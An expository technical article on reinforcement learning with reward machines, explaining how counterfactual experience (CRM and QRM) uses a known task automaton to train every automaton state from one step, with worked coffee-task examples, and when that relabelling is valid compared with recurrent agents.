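# Counterfactual experience, options and reward shaping from a known task automaton, and how far they explain the sample-efficiency gap over recurrent agents

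## What does an agent with a task automaton know that a recurrent agent does not?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in a state s, chooses an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a number r, the reward. The standard model of this loop is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Many algorithms do this by estimating Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. Q-learning, the simplest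 such algorithm, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) after every step part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This update is valid however the agent chose a, so Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the best policy from steps that a different policy produced.

"Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. In many ordinary tasks, the reward also depends on what the agent did earlier in the episode. Such a reward is non-Markovian, and an agent that faces one generally needs memory. A recurrent agent uses a neural network that learns what to remember. Alternatively, someone writes the task as a finite automaton, and the agent tracks the automaton's current state. The two kinds of agent can differ widely in sample efficiency, meaning how few environment steps they need to reach a given level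 of performance. It isn't obvious how much of that difference comes from the memory itself and how much from other things an agent can do with an automaton.

### The coffee task

The usual example comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid that represents an office building. It picks up coffee by stepping on a cell with a coffee machine, delivers it by stepping on the office cell, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything. The reward is 1 for delivery and 0 for everything else.

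*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives coordinates for a version of the task without the decorations. The agent starts at (4,6), with the coffee machine one cell to the left at (3,6) and the office two cells down at (4,4). The shortest solution is left, right, down, down. It passes through (4,6) twice, and the agent has to leave that cell leftwards the first time and downwards the second. A deterministic policy that looks only at position has a single entry for (4,6). If that entry is "left", the agent gets the coffee, steps back and goes left again, forever, and if it is "down", the agent reaches the office without coffee.

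This rules out only the short route. If the floor plan contains a loop through both the coffee machine and the office, a position-only policy can follow the loop and eventually deliver coffee. A policy that flips a coin at (4,6) will also sometimes go left and then down. Both policies waste steps, which reduces the discounted reward. If the coffee machine is at the end of a corridor one cell wide, the agent can't follow a loop because it must walk through each corridor cell in both directions.

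Learning also suffers. For a Q-learner that sees only position, the same step into the office gives a reward of 1 on some visits and 0 on others, and nothing in (s, a, s′) distinguishes the two cases. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, tested this in a similar building of 15 by 11 cells. One of their tasks was to visit the left inner office, then the right one, then return to the start, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Q-learning on position alone scored poorly, while learners with an automaton reached the best possible score. In a continuous version of the building, Krug and Neider gave a deep Q-network (DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) the last 100 states as input. That should have been enough history to cover the task, but the network still did worse than the automaton-based learners. So giving an agent the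 history is not enough to give it a usable summary of that history. However, the automaton-based learners also updated their values for every automaton state after every step, and the comparison included no agent that had the automaton state without those extra updates.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events from the environment and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it over a set P of propositional symbols, each of which stands for an event such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The machine has five parts:

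- U, a finite set of automaton states;
- u₀, the initial state, a member of U;
- F, a finite set of terminal states, separate from U;
- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes the current automaton state and the set of events that just occurred and returns the next automaton state;
- δᵣ, the reward function, which assigns to each automaton state in U a whole reward function over environment steps (s, a, s′).

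In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes the automaton state and the current events and returns a number. The coffee machine is of this kind. Other works assign the reward slightly differently. *RM-VLM* (2026), for instance, attaches it to the pair of automaton states before and after the transition. A task whose reward is already Markovian fits into a machine with one state.

The labelling function L connects the automaton to the environment. It takes a step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of events that occurred in it. Someone has to build this detector, which Krug and Neider consider the main practical weakness of reward machines, because each new environment and task requires expert input, and even a simple reward for reaching a cell needs an event defined for that cell.

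The automaton for the coffee task has two non-terminal states, u₀ before the agent has coffee and u₁ after. In either state, stepping on a decoration moves the automaton to a terminal state and ends the episode with reward 0. In u₀, reaching the coffee machine moves the automaton to u₁, also with reward 0, and any other step, including a visit to the office, leaves it in u₀. In u₁, reaching the office ends the episode with reward 1, and any other step leaves the automaton in u₁. Along the route left, right, down, down, the automaton changes from u₀ to u₁ after the first move, stays there for the next two, and reaches a terminal state on the fourth, with reward 1.

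### Why the pair of states is enough

Suppose the agent now sees the pair (s, u), its position together with the automaton state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the task becomes an ordinary MDP over such pairs. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is

p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The first factor doesn't depend on u, because the walls and doors of the building are the same whether or not the agent is carrying coffee. The next automaton state u′ and the reward depend only on u and the step just made, not on earlier history, so the Markov property holds. Any policy over pairs earns the same expected return in this product MDP as in the original task, so an algorithm that finds optimal policies for MDPs will find them here too.

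The automaton greatly compresses the agent's history. With four actions there are more than a trillion different action sequences of length twenty, and the coffee automaton sorts every one that hasn't completed the task into "no coffee yet" or "has coffee". On a grid the size of Krug and Neider's, with 165 cells, the agent has about 330 pairs of cell and automaton state to learn.

The product baseline is an ordinary learner that runs on these pairs and makes no other use of the automaton. Its Q-learning form keeps a table Q(s, u, a), treating u as one more coordinate, and moves the entry for the pair it was actually in towards r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′). If the agent enters the office before it has any coffee, the baseline learns that the office is a poor place to look for coffee, but nothing about how to get to the office once it has some.

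Standard procedures can build the automaton from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends propositional logic with operators such as "eventually" and "until", so nobody needs to draw it by hand. For tasks that finish, the result is a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite event sequences satisfying the formula (*Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, 2026). *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) turns acceptance into an output of 1 if the task is satisfied, −1 if the agent can no longer satisfy it, and 0 if it is still open. For tasks that never finish, such as patrolling two rooms indefinitely, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

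A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can distinguish only a fixed number of kinds of history and cannot count without bound. A reward machine can reward the agent for making exactly three deliveries, or three hundred, by having a state for each count, but *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes a counting task with a parameter N for which no single reward machine works for every N. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward machines with a stack, and earlier work on counting reward automata adds counters.

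### How a recurrent agent gets its memory

A recurrent agent starts with none of this. It has a hidden state h, a vector of numbers that a neural network updates at every step from the old h and the new observation, and its policy chooses actions based on h. What h contains therefore depends on the network's weights. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) gives the standard reading of h as a filter that compresses past observations and actions into a belief about the true state of the world. Training uses backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network over a stretch of the episode and passes gradients backwards from later rewards to the earlier steps at which the network could have stored something useful. This procedure does not guarantee that h will summarise everything in the history that matters for acting well, which is the ideal according to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026).

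In the coffee task, h needs to hold one bit, whether the agent has coffee. Before gradient descent can train the network to do this, the agent must reach the coffee machine and then the office by chance, without breaking any decorations. Implementations also commonly stop the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. If the agent picked up the coffee more than that many steps before delivering it, no gradient from the delivery reaches the step where the network should have stored the bit.

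*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) offers some evidence on how much this matters. One of its environments is close to the coffee task in its memory demands. The agent can see a cue object near the start, has to remember it down a corridor, and must then turn the correct way at a junction, so guessing succeeds half the time. After 20 million steps with a narrow field of view, three of the five memory networks tested, including the widely used LSTM, still succeeded in only 49 to 50 per cent of episodes. When a bonus rewarded the agent for seeing new things, the same three networks reached between 91 and 98 per cent, while a network without memory rose from 35 per cent to 50, which is no better than guessing. The three networks had been able to hold the one bit they needed all along, but without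 the bonus they had lacked the experience that made it useful to remember.

A second environment, in which the agent has to find and remember an invisible path, was harder. A small penalty for stepping off the path, which leaves the best policy unchanged, reduced every network's success rate to zero, because the agents settled into cells where they could not be penalised. Rewarding them instead for progress along the path raised one network's success rate from 16 to 75 per cent. These results come from small gridworlds, with one training algorithm and one set of hyperparameters for all networks, and careful tuning would probably change the numbers. An agent that tracks the coffee automaton has the relevant bit from its first episode, before it has earned any reward.

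A reward machine supplies the memory that the reward depends on, which is enough in the coffee task because the agent sees the rest of the environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the agent does not. In the cookie domain, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, the agent sees only the room it is in, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. The smallest machine that outputs the correct rewards contains no information about where the cookie might be. A machine with four states (no cookie, cookie somewhere, cookie in the green room, cookie in the blue room) outputs the same rewards and also makes the task Markovian over pairs of observation and automaton state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such a machine perfect, meaning that, given the current observation, automaton state and action, the rest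 of the history does not help predict the next observation and reward. The invisible-path task has the same problem, since a one-state machine reproduces its return without tracking the path. When the machine is imperfect, a recurrent agent may well learn something useful that the automaton does not encode.

### Three levels of access

"Having the automaton" can mean quite different things. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) are unusually explicit about which meaning they assume.

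A recurrent agent has reward-only access, which means it receives observations and rewards and has to build its own memory. Trapasso and colleagues set this case aside as a partially observable problem.

With state access, the agent also observes the current automaton state u at every step, but it does not know what would make u change or what reward a change would bring. The product baseline needs only this access, though an agent can do more with it. Trapasso and colleagues' algorithm QR-Max observes u and builds an explicit model of the environment. Since the movement probabilities p(s′ | s, a) are the same in every automaton state, it learns them once and reuses them everywhere. Suppose there are 165 cells, four actions and two automaton states, and the agent needs ten visits before it treats a movement estimate as reliable. A learner that models each pair of cell and automaton state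 as a separate, unrelated state needs up to 13,200 visits. QR-Max needs 6,600 for the movements, plus 330 single observations of how the automaton responds.

An agent with full access has the functions δᵤ and δᵣ and the labelling function, so it can evaluate them for automaton states that it is not in. For example, it can compute the reward it would have received for stepping into the office with coffee, even if it has never carried any. Three methods depend on this. Counterfactual experience relabels each environment step for every automaton state, so that one step trains them all. Options split the task along the automaton's edges into sub-policies such as "get coffee". Potential-based shaping uses the automaton alone to compute a bonus for moving closer to completion. An agent with state access could in principle learn enough to use these methods by recording how u changes and what reward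 each change brings, but this learning takes environment steps.

A typical experiment compares an agent that has full access to the automaton with an LSTM agent that has reward-only access. The automaton agent starts with a correct memory and has methods that learn more from each step. Its event detectors may be a further advantage, unless the experimenter also feeds their output to the LSTM. The gap between the two learning curves doesn't by itself show how much each of these contributes. To separate them, the experiment also needs an agent that sees the automaton state u but nothing else about the automaton.

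## How can one step of experience teach every automaton state?

The product baseline learns from each step only for the automaton state in which the step occurred. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method that uses full access to the automaton to compute what the same step would have earned from every automaton state, and learns from all the results.

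### The algorithm

With Q-learning, CRM keeps the same table Q(s, u, a) as the product baseline. Each step of an episode goes as follows.

1. The agent, in environment state s and automaton state u, chooses an action a. Usually this is the action with the highest Q(s, u, a), but with a small probability ε it is a random one.
2. The agent carries out a and observes the next state s′.
3. The labelling function returns the events L(s, a, s′).
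4. For every non-terminal automaton state ū, the agent computes the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′) and the successor ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)).
5. For every ū, the agent moves Q(s, ū, a) part of the way towards r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′). If s′ or ū′ is terminal, the target is r̄ alone.
6. The episode continues from s′ and the successor of u, the automaton state the agent was really in.

So each environment step produces the set of experiences

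{(s, ū, a, r̄, s′, ū′) : ū ∈ U},

with r̄ and ū′ as in step 4. The member with ū = u is what really happened, and the others are counterfactual copies. In tabular Q-learning this takes two more lines of code than the baseline, one to build the set and one to loop over it.

Every copy keeps the environment transition (s, a, s′) that the agent actually experienced, so CRM, unlike QR-Max, needs no model of the building to predict where the agent would have ended up.

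Some copies describe situations that can't occur. An agent that has just stepped onto the coffee machine always has coffee, but CRM also updates the value of leaving that cell without coffee. When values are stored in a table, this wastes a little computation but does no other harm, because the value of a reachable situation never depends on the value of an unreachable one.

### The coffee task with numbers

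In the small version of the task, the agent starts at (4,6), the coffee machine is at (3,6) and the office is at (4,4). Every value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent moves down to (4,5) and then down again into the office without having found the coffee.

CRM produces two transitions for that last move. The real one starts in u₀, earns 0 and stays in u₀, so Q((4,5), u₀, down) remains at 0. The counterfactual one starts in u₁, where entering the office earns 1 and completes the task. Its target is 1, so Q((4,5), u₁, down) rises from 0 to 0.5. The agent now has a positive value for delivering coffee from (4,5), although it has never held coffee.

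Suppose the agent later walks down from (4,6) again, still without coffee. For the first move, the copy from u₁ has reward 0 and leads to (4,5) with coffee, where the best value is now 0.5. The target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Q((4,6), u₁, down) rises to 0.225. The second move, into the office, raises Q((4,5), u₁, down) from 0.5 to 0.75.

The agent now finds the coffee and delivers it twice by the shortest route (left, right, down, down). The table shows the values of the four moves on that route.

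| After | Left from (4,6), no coffee | Right from (3,6), with coffee | Down from (4,6), with coffee | Down from (4,5), with coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walk to the office without coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second walk without coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| First delivery | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Second delivery | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

For the product baseline, the two walks without coffee leave all four values at 0. Its first delivery produces the first row of the table, and it needs four deliveries to reach the last row. The CRM agent therefore learns as much from each walk without coffee as the baseline learns from one delivery. This helps most at the beginning, when the baseline has to complete the whole task by chance before it learns anything about how to do so. The CRM agent only has to find the coffee and step back to (4,6), and from there its highest-valued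 moves lead to the office.

In their gridworld experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues used this learning rate and γ but started every value at 2, which is more than any move in the coffee task can earn. The first step into the office would then lower Q((4,5), u₁, down) from 2 to 1.5. Because updates lower the values of tried moves, untried moves look better and the agent explores more.

### Why the copies don't mislead a table

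Learning from things that did not happen is safe with a table of values. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a two-line proof that relies on the standard one for Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan published in 1992. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of an MDP if it keeps updating every state-action pair, with suitably shrinking learning rates, and if the next states it records are true samples from the transition probabilities.

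Only the last condition could be in doubt here. For a copy that starts in ū, it requires s′ to be as likely after (s, ū, a) as after (s, u, a). This holds because the movement probabilities p(s′ | s, a) in the product MDP don't depend on the automaton state. Suppose the floor is slippery and "down" sends the agent sideways one time in ten. Even if the agent records all its slips without coffee, it would slip just as often with coffee, so the entry for u₁ receives slips in the right proportion. If carrying coffee made the agent slip more, the copies would be biased. The reward in each copy is also exact, since it comes from the same function that computes the agent's actual reward.

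The copies also make the first condition easier to meet. On the 165-cell grid with four actions, the product baseline has to keep trying 1,320 combinations of cell, automaton state and action. With CRM, trying an action in a cell counts for both automaton states, so the agent only has to keep trying the 660 combinations of cell and action.

The theorem's guarantee is fairly weak, though. The product baseline converges to the same optimal values, so convergence cannot explain why CRM would be faster. In some tasks, CRM would hardly be faster at all. For example, if the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, the agent never enters the office without coffee. The copies then never contain a reward that the real transition lacks, and the first reward arrives no sooner than it would for the baseline. Toro Icarte and colleagues built one of their robot tasks this way, with a line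 of points that the robot has to pass in order and a large reward only at the last.

The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions. A fixed learning rate of 0.5 does not meet the condition on learning rates. This is harmless on a grid where every move succeeds, but on a slippery floor the values would keep fluctuating. The proof also does not extend to neural networks. Updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but updating a network's weights also changes its estimates for other situations, including those used to compute its next targets. DQN has no general guarantee of convergence even on an ordinary MDP, and adding copies does not give it one.

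### QRM, the earlier version

Updating many sub-tasks from one step is an older idea than reward machines. LPOPL, a 2018 method by some of the same researchers, worked directly on LTL formulas. After the agent gets coffee, the formula "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office" leaves the remainder "eventually the office". *Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (2023) describes how LPOPL extracts all such remainders from a set of tasks, learns a separate Q-function for each, and updates them all at every step. Two tasks that leave the same remainder, such as "coffee, then office" and "mail, then office", can share the Q-function learned for it.

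Later in 2018 the same idea reappeared with automata. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed reward machines together with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). QRM keeps a separate value function Q_u(s, a) for each automaton state u. After a step (s, a, s′) it moves every Q_u(s, a) towards

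r + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′),

where r and u′ are the reward and successor that the automaton gives from u. The maximum comes from the successor's function because that is the one the agent would consult next.

QRM was a multitask method from the start. In the paper's running example, the agent has three tasks in the office building: deliver coffee, patrol four locations, and deliver both coffee and mail. Their automata have 4, 4 and 5 states, so one step updates 13 value functions. If the agent enters the office while patrolling, it learns something about both deliveries, though nothing useful about the patrol. For tasks with too many automaton states, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested updating a random subset at each step.

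Tabular QRM and CRM are the same algorithm. CRM's table Q(s, u, a) is QRM's smaller tables stacked together, and the updates are identical. The 2018 convergence proof relies on the same correspondence with Q-learning on the product MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that ε-greedy exploration tries every action infinitely often, which is true at least in states the agent can keep returning to.

QRM and CRM differ when they use neural networks. QRM trains one network per automaton state, and each network's targets depend on the outputs of others. CRM trains a single network that takes the automaton state as an additional input. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested both in a continuous domain where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order, and found that they performed about equally well. Each QRM network had six hidden layers of 64 units, with about 20,000 weights between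 hidden layers, while the CRM network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, with about two million.

The single network plausibly needs more capacity because it has to represent what to do in every automaton state. But it can share what those states have in common, such as how the balls move, while separate networks must each learn this. With separate networks, training for one automaton state can't disturb the values for another. Toro Icarte and colleagues left this trade-off to future work, and their comparison doesn't settle it because the architecture and the number of networks changed together. They give a mostly practical reason for preferring CRM: it is trivial to add to an existing learner, whereas they found it unclear how to combine QRM with DDPG, the algorithm they used for continuous actions.

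The journal paper that introduced CRM, first circulated in 2020 and published in 2022, also attached reward functions to automaton states instead of transitions and added explicit terminal states. It included single-task experiments because the 2018 paper had tested only multitask learning, and Toro Icarte and colleagues found that readers had concluded QRM worked only in that setting. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) had already used the relabelling for an agent that is unsure which of several specifications it should satisfy. Later work keeps the convergence argument and adds counters (*Counting Reward Automata*, 2023) or clocks (*About Time*, 2025) to the automaton.

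Papers use these abbreviations inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) uses "QRM" for the plain product baseline, without counterfactual updates. In *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025), "CRM" stands for "contextual reward machine", so its "PPO with CRM" is a different method from the one described here.

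### Copies in a replay buffer

DQN learns from random batches of past transitions, which it stores in a replay buffer. CRM adds one transition per automaton state to this buffer after every step and leaves the rest of the learner unchanged. Hindsight experience replay, an earlier method, relabels stored transitions in a similar way. It changes the goal, so that a failed attempt to reach one place becomes a successful attempt to reach another. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that an automaton can express tasks that a goal state cannot, such as reaching a place while avoiding certain objects, or going back and forth indefinitely. But hindsight experience replay can produce policies that work for goals the agent never trained on, and they did not know how to make CRM do the same for new reward machines.

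The buffer and batches have to grow with the number of automaton states, |U|. For the coloured balls, the baseline drew 32 transitions per step from a buffer of 50,000, and CRM drew 32 × |U| from a buffer of 50,000 × |U|. At the original buffer size, the |U| copies of each step would have pushed old steps out |U| times as fast. With both sizes scaled, the buffer still covers the last 50,000 environment steps, and the learner draws each stored transition about 32 times on average before discarding it, as in the baseline. But the CRM network also trains on |U| times as much data per environment step.

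Learners usually store a flag with each transition that indicates whether the episode ended there, and they add the value of the next state only if it did not. Each copy needs its own flag, because when the agent enters the office without coffee, the real episode continues while the copy from u₁ has completed the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues' tabular algorithm checks each copy separately. In *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, Sun and Lespérance's pseudocode for their deep version computes one flag from s′ and attaches it to every copy. Following it literally on a task that ends would add a meaningless "next value" to exactly those copies that carry the final reward.

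DQN needs a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, DDPG uses an "actor" network to output an action and a "critic" network to estimate its Q-value. It trains both on experience from a replay buffer. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) are later algorithms of the same type. SAC also rewards the policy for staying random, and TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates to counteract overestimation. Sun and Lespérance added CRM to SAC and TD3, again by putting the copies in the buffer.

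These learners can use the copies because they are all off-policy and learn from single transitions. Training the critic on a copy (s, ū, a, r̄, s′, ū′) requires the outcome of a, but not the reason the agent chose it. To estimate the value of what follows, the learner uses the action its current policy would take in (s′, ū′), or the maximum value over all actions there, rather than the action the agent actually took next.

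Off-policy algorithms don't always benefit from the copies, however. TD3 with copies failed on Sun and Lespérance's robot tasks, although TD3 without them managed the easier ones. Sun and Lespérance suggest that taking the lower of two estimates hides the high value of moves that change the automaton state. This can't be the whole explanation, since their SAC version also takes the lower of two estimates and did best. They also suggest that the noise TD3 adds to the actions in its targets could be responsible. They used the same hyperparameters throughout, which may have suited TD3 badly.

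### Why PPO can't use them directly

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns from actions that the current policy has just taken. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. This update is correct only if the actions in the data occur about as often as the current policy would choose them.

The copies break this condition. Suppose that at (4,6) the policy goes down with probability 0.9 if the agent has coffee and 0.05 if it doesn't. Steps recorded without coffee contain far too few "down" moves to represent the policy with coffee. In principle, weighting each copy by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, corrects for this. But the weights multiply over several steps, so two such moves in a row get a weight of 324, and a few rare trajectories dominate the estimate.

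PPO's built-in limit on how far each update can change the policy doesn't solve the problem. The limit applies to the ratio of the new policy's probability of a to the old policy's. If both probabilities are for the copy's automaton state ū, the ratio starts at 1 for every copy and doesn't reflect that the agent chose a in a different automaton state.

PPO also usually judges an action by the rewards over many subsequent steps. After a copied transition from u₁, the agent still chose its next real action without coffee. Running the automaton from u₁ along the whole recorded trajectory would give a consistent sequence of rewards, but the policy would still have chosen the actions for the real automaton states rather than the counterfactual ones.

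Sun and Lespérance tried PPO with counterfactual copies and report that it learned very poorly. They write that it is "not clear" how on-policy methods could use counterfactual experiences effectively, and leave the question to future work. An on-policy learner can still take the automaton state as an input, as the product baseline does, so it gets the memory without reusing experience this way.

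## When is counterfactual experience valid, and how far can it be extended?

The convergence argument for CRM relies on one fact about the office building: the agent moves the same way with coffee as without it. Written out, the condition is that for every environment state s, action a and automaton state u,

P(s′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a).

The reward and the next automaton state can depend on u in any way.

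The condition holds when past events affect only the reward. It fails when they also change what actions do and s doesn't record the change. Suppose a delivery robot brakes more slowly once it has picked up a heavy parcel. If s contains only position and speed, the robot learns from the copies that it can stop as quickly loaded as empty. Adding the load to s restores the condition.

The condition can also hold for only some automaton states. A step recorded in u is a fair sample for ū whenever P(s′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, ū, a), so an agent can still share steps among automaton states that have the same dynamics.

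### When the automaton state changes the dynamics

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi et al., 2026) uses such groups. In its environments, a certain sequence of events permanently switches the dynamics from Phase 1 to Phase 2. Unlike a reward machine, which tracks rewards, the automaton tracks the effects of actions, because the reward depends only on the current step.

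One environment is a stylised gene therapy on a 5 by 5 grid. In Phase 1 the patient's symptom level rises by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, and in Phase 2 it falls by 1 with the same probability. The agent triggers Phase 2 by visiting gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order. If the agent copied every step to every automaton state, as CRM does, most of its early experience would show symptoms still rising in the "cured" state, so the agent would see no benefit in the cure.

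Corazza and colleagues propose updating another automaton state only if it belongs to the same phase as the current one. The therapy automaton has four states in Phase 1, before the switch, and one in Phase 2, so a step in Phase 1 trains four states and a step in Phase 2 trains one. With the correct automaton, every update uses a valid sample and Q-learning keeps its convergence guarantee.

In the other environment, the agent controls the traffic lights on a road with three intersections, and a certain rhythm of light changes makes queues build up faster for the rest of the episode. The automaton for this environment has six states before queues start building up faster and one after. Corazza and colleagues trained Q-learning agents that knew the automaton, with and without the extra updates, for 500,000 steps on each of 50 random seeds. Episodes lasted up to 100 steps, and an agent could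 earn a reward of at most 1 per step.

| | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton states updated per step, first 100,000 steps | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Gain in mean return from the copies, first 100,000 steps | 3.4 | 16.2 |
| Final return without copies | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| Final return with copies | 86.1 | 66.6 |

The agent without copies is the product baseline, which already has the right memory, so the comparison isolates the effect of the copies. The early gain is much larger in traffic, where random actions rarely complete the harmful rhythm and nearly every step trains all six states. Therapy agents soon learn to trigger the cure, then spend most of their time in the one state whose experience can't be used to train the others.

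The difference in final return is harder to interpret. The therapy agents without copies had stopped improving by the end, and they reached the cure later. At step 10, 53.5 per cent of their episodes were in Phase 2, compared with 89.9 per cent with copies. Both versions have the same optimal policy, so the agents without copies had converged on a worse policy. However, each copy also counts towards the schedule that lowers the learning rate, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the extra data from that of the change in learning rate.

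The rule depends on knowing the phase. The main agent that Corazza and colleagues study infers the automaton during training, and its early versions can be wrong. If the agent mistakes a Phase 2 step for a Phase 1 step, it updates all the Phase 1 states with a sample from the wrong dynamics. The opposite mistake affects only the state the agent is in, because an inferred automaton never has more than one Phase 2 state. An automaton that is wrong about the phase keeps producing bad samples until it is corrected. If the agent eventually finds a correct automaton, the errors are temporary, because Q-learning converges from any starting values. In the experiments, the agent last revised its automaton within 80,000 steps in therapy and 29,000 in traffic, and with copies it finished within 0.1 points of the agent that knew the automaton from the start.

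### When the automaton state reveals something hidden

The dynamics can also appear to depend on the automaton state because the agent sees only part of the environment. For example, suppose a corridor has a closed door at its right-hand end and a button five cells to the left of the cell in front of the door. Stepping on the button opens the door for the rest of the episode. The agent can see which cell it is in but not whether the door is open. Reaching the room behind the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The automaton is in u₀ until the agent steps on the button and in u₁ afterwards.

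Together, the cell and automaton state contain everything the agent needs, so the product baseline can learn this task. With γ = 0.9, moving right in front of the open door is worth 1. In front of the closed door, the best plan is to move five cells left to the button, five back and one through the door, which is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Bumping into the door once first reduces the value to 0.31.

An agent that already has these correct values now learns with CRM at a learning rate of 0.5. It opens the door and walks through. The copy for u₀ records that moving right from this cell earned 1, which raises the value of walking into the *closed* door from 0.31 to 0.66. In the next episode the agent starts in front of the closed door and walks into it. Each bump lowers the value by 5 per cent, so the agent bumps into the door thirteen times before fetching the button has the higher value.

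The bumps also do damage, because their copies record moving right in u₁ as leaving the agent where it is. After five bumps, the value of going through the open door has fallen from 1 to 0.77. Stepping away from the door and coming back has a value of 0.81, so when the agent returns from the button, it turns away from the door it has just opened. More training doesn't fix this, since every further bump and every further success produces another false copy. If the agent could see the door, s would differ between the two cases and the problem would disappear.

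*Learning Reward Machines* describes this bias in a setting where the automaton serves as memory for an agent that sees only the room it is in. An experience may be likely in one automaton state and impossible in another, but QRM would use it to update both. Even a machine that is perfect in the paper's sense has this problem. In the cookie domain, for example, the machine has a state that means "the cookie is in the green room" because being in that state changes what the agent should expect to see there.

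Their partial remedy is a filter. For each automaton state u and set of current events σ, the agent keeps a list of the event sets that have followed in its training data. It uses an experience to update u only if the events in that experience are on the list. If the agent enters the green room and sees a cookie, for example, the filter prevents this experience from updating the states "no cookie" and "cookie in the blue room", because the agent could not see a cookie in the green room in either state.

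On the corridor task, the filter would fix half of the problem. It would keep the false success out of u₀, because no agent has ever entered the far room in u₀. But a bump produces no event, which is an ordinary outcome in u₁, so the bumps would pass the filter and still lower the value of the open door.

Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example where the filter fails completely. An invisible force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie, and pressing a button switches the force off. The same movements are possible with the force on or off, and only their probabilities change, so the filter lets every experience through.

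Another, less obvious weakness of the filter is that it selects experiences by their outcomes. Suppose a cookie is equally likely to appear in the green or the blue room after the agent presses the button. The agent enters the green room ten times after pressing the button and finds five cookies, then ten times without pressing it and finds none. An empty green room is possible in the state "cookie somewhere", so the filter adds all ten visits without a button press to that state's data. The data now show 5 cookies in 20 visits, when the true rate is one in two. The rule that Corazza and colleagues use avoids this because it selects which states to update from the current automaton state alone, before the agent sees what happens.

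In practice the filtered updates still helped. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared deep QRM using the filter with a double DQN (a DQN variant that reduces overestimation) that took the automaton state as an extra input. Both learned their reward machine from experience. Over 30 runs in each of three partially observable domains, deep QRM learned faster, and in a domain with two keys and two locked doors it reached considerably better policies. It was less stable when the search procedure found poorer machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues think this is because QRM relies more heavily on the machine's structure. Unlike the double DQN, QRM also has a separate network for each automaton state, so the counterfactual experience may not account for the whole difference.

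### Tasks that never finish

*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) applies counterfactual updates to tasks that never end, using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This type of automaton can be nondeterministic at first but is deterministic from a certain point on.

The doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) covers the same method and uses the formula "from some point on *a* always holds, and *c* never happens" as an example. No finite stretch of experience can show that *a* will hold forever, so the agent chooses when to jump to an automaton state that checks whether *a* holds from then on. With counterfactual updates, a step on which *a* holds trains this checking state even if the agent hasn't jumped yet, and a step on which *a* fails shows what the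 agent would have lost by jumping earlier.

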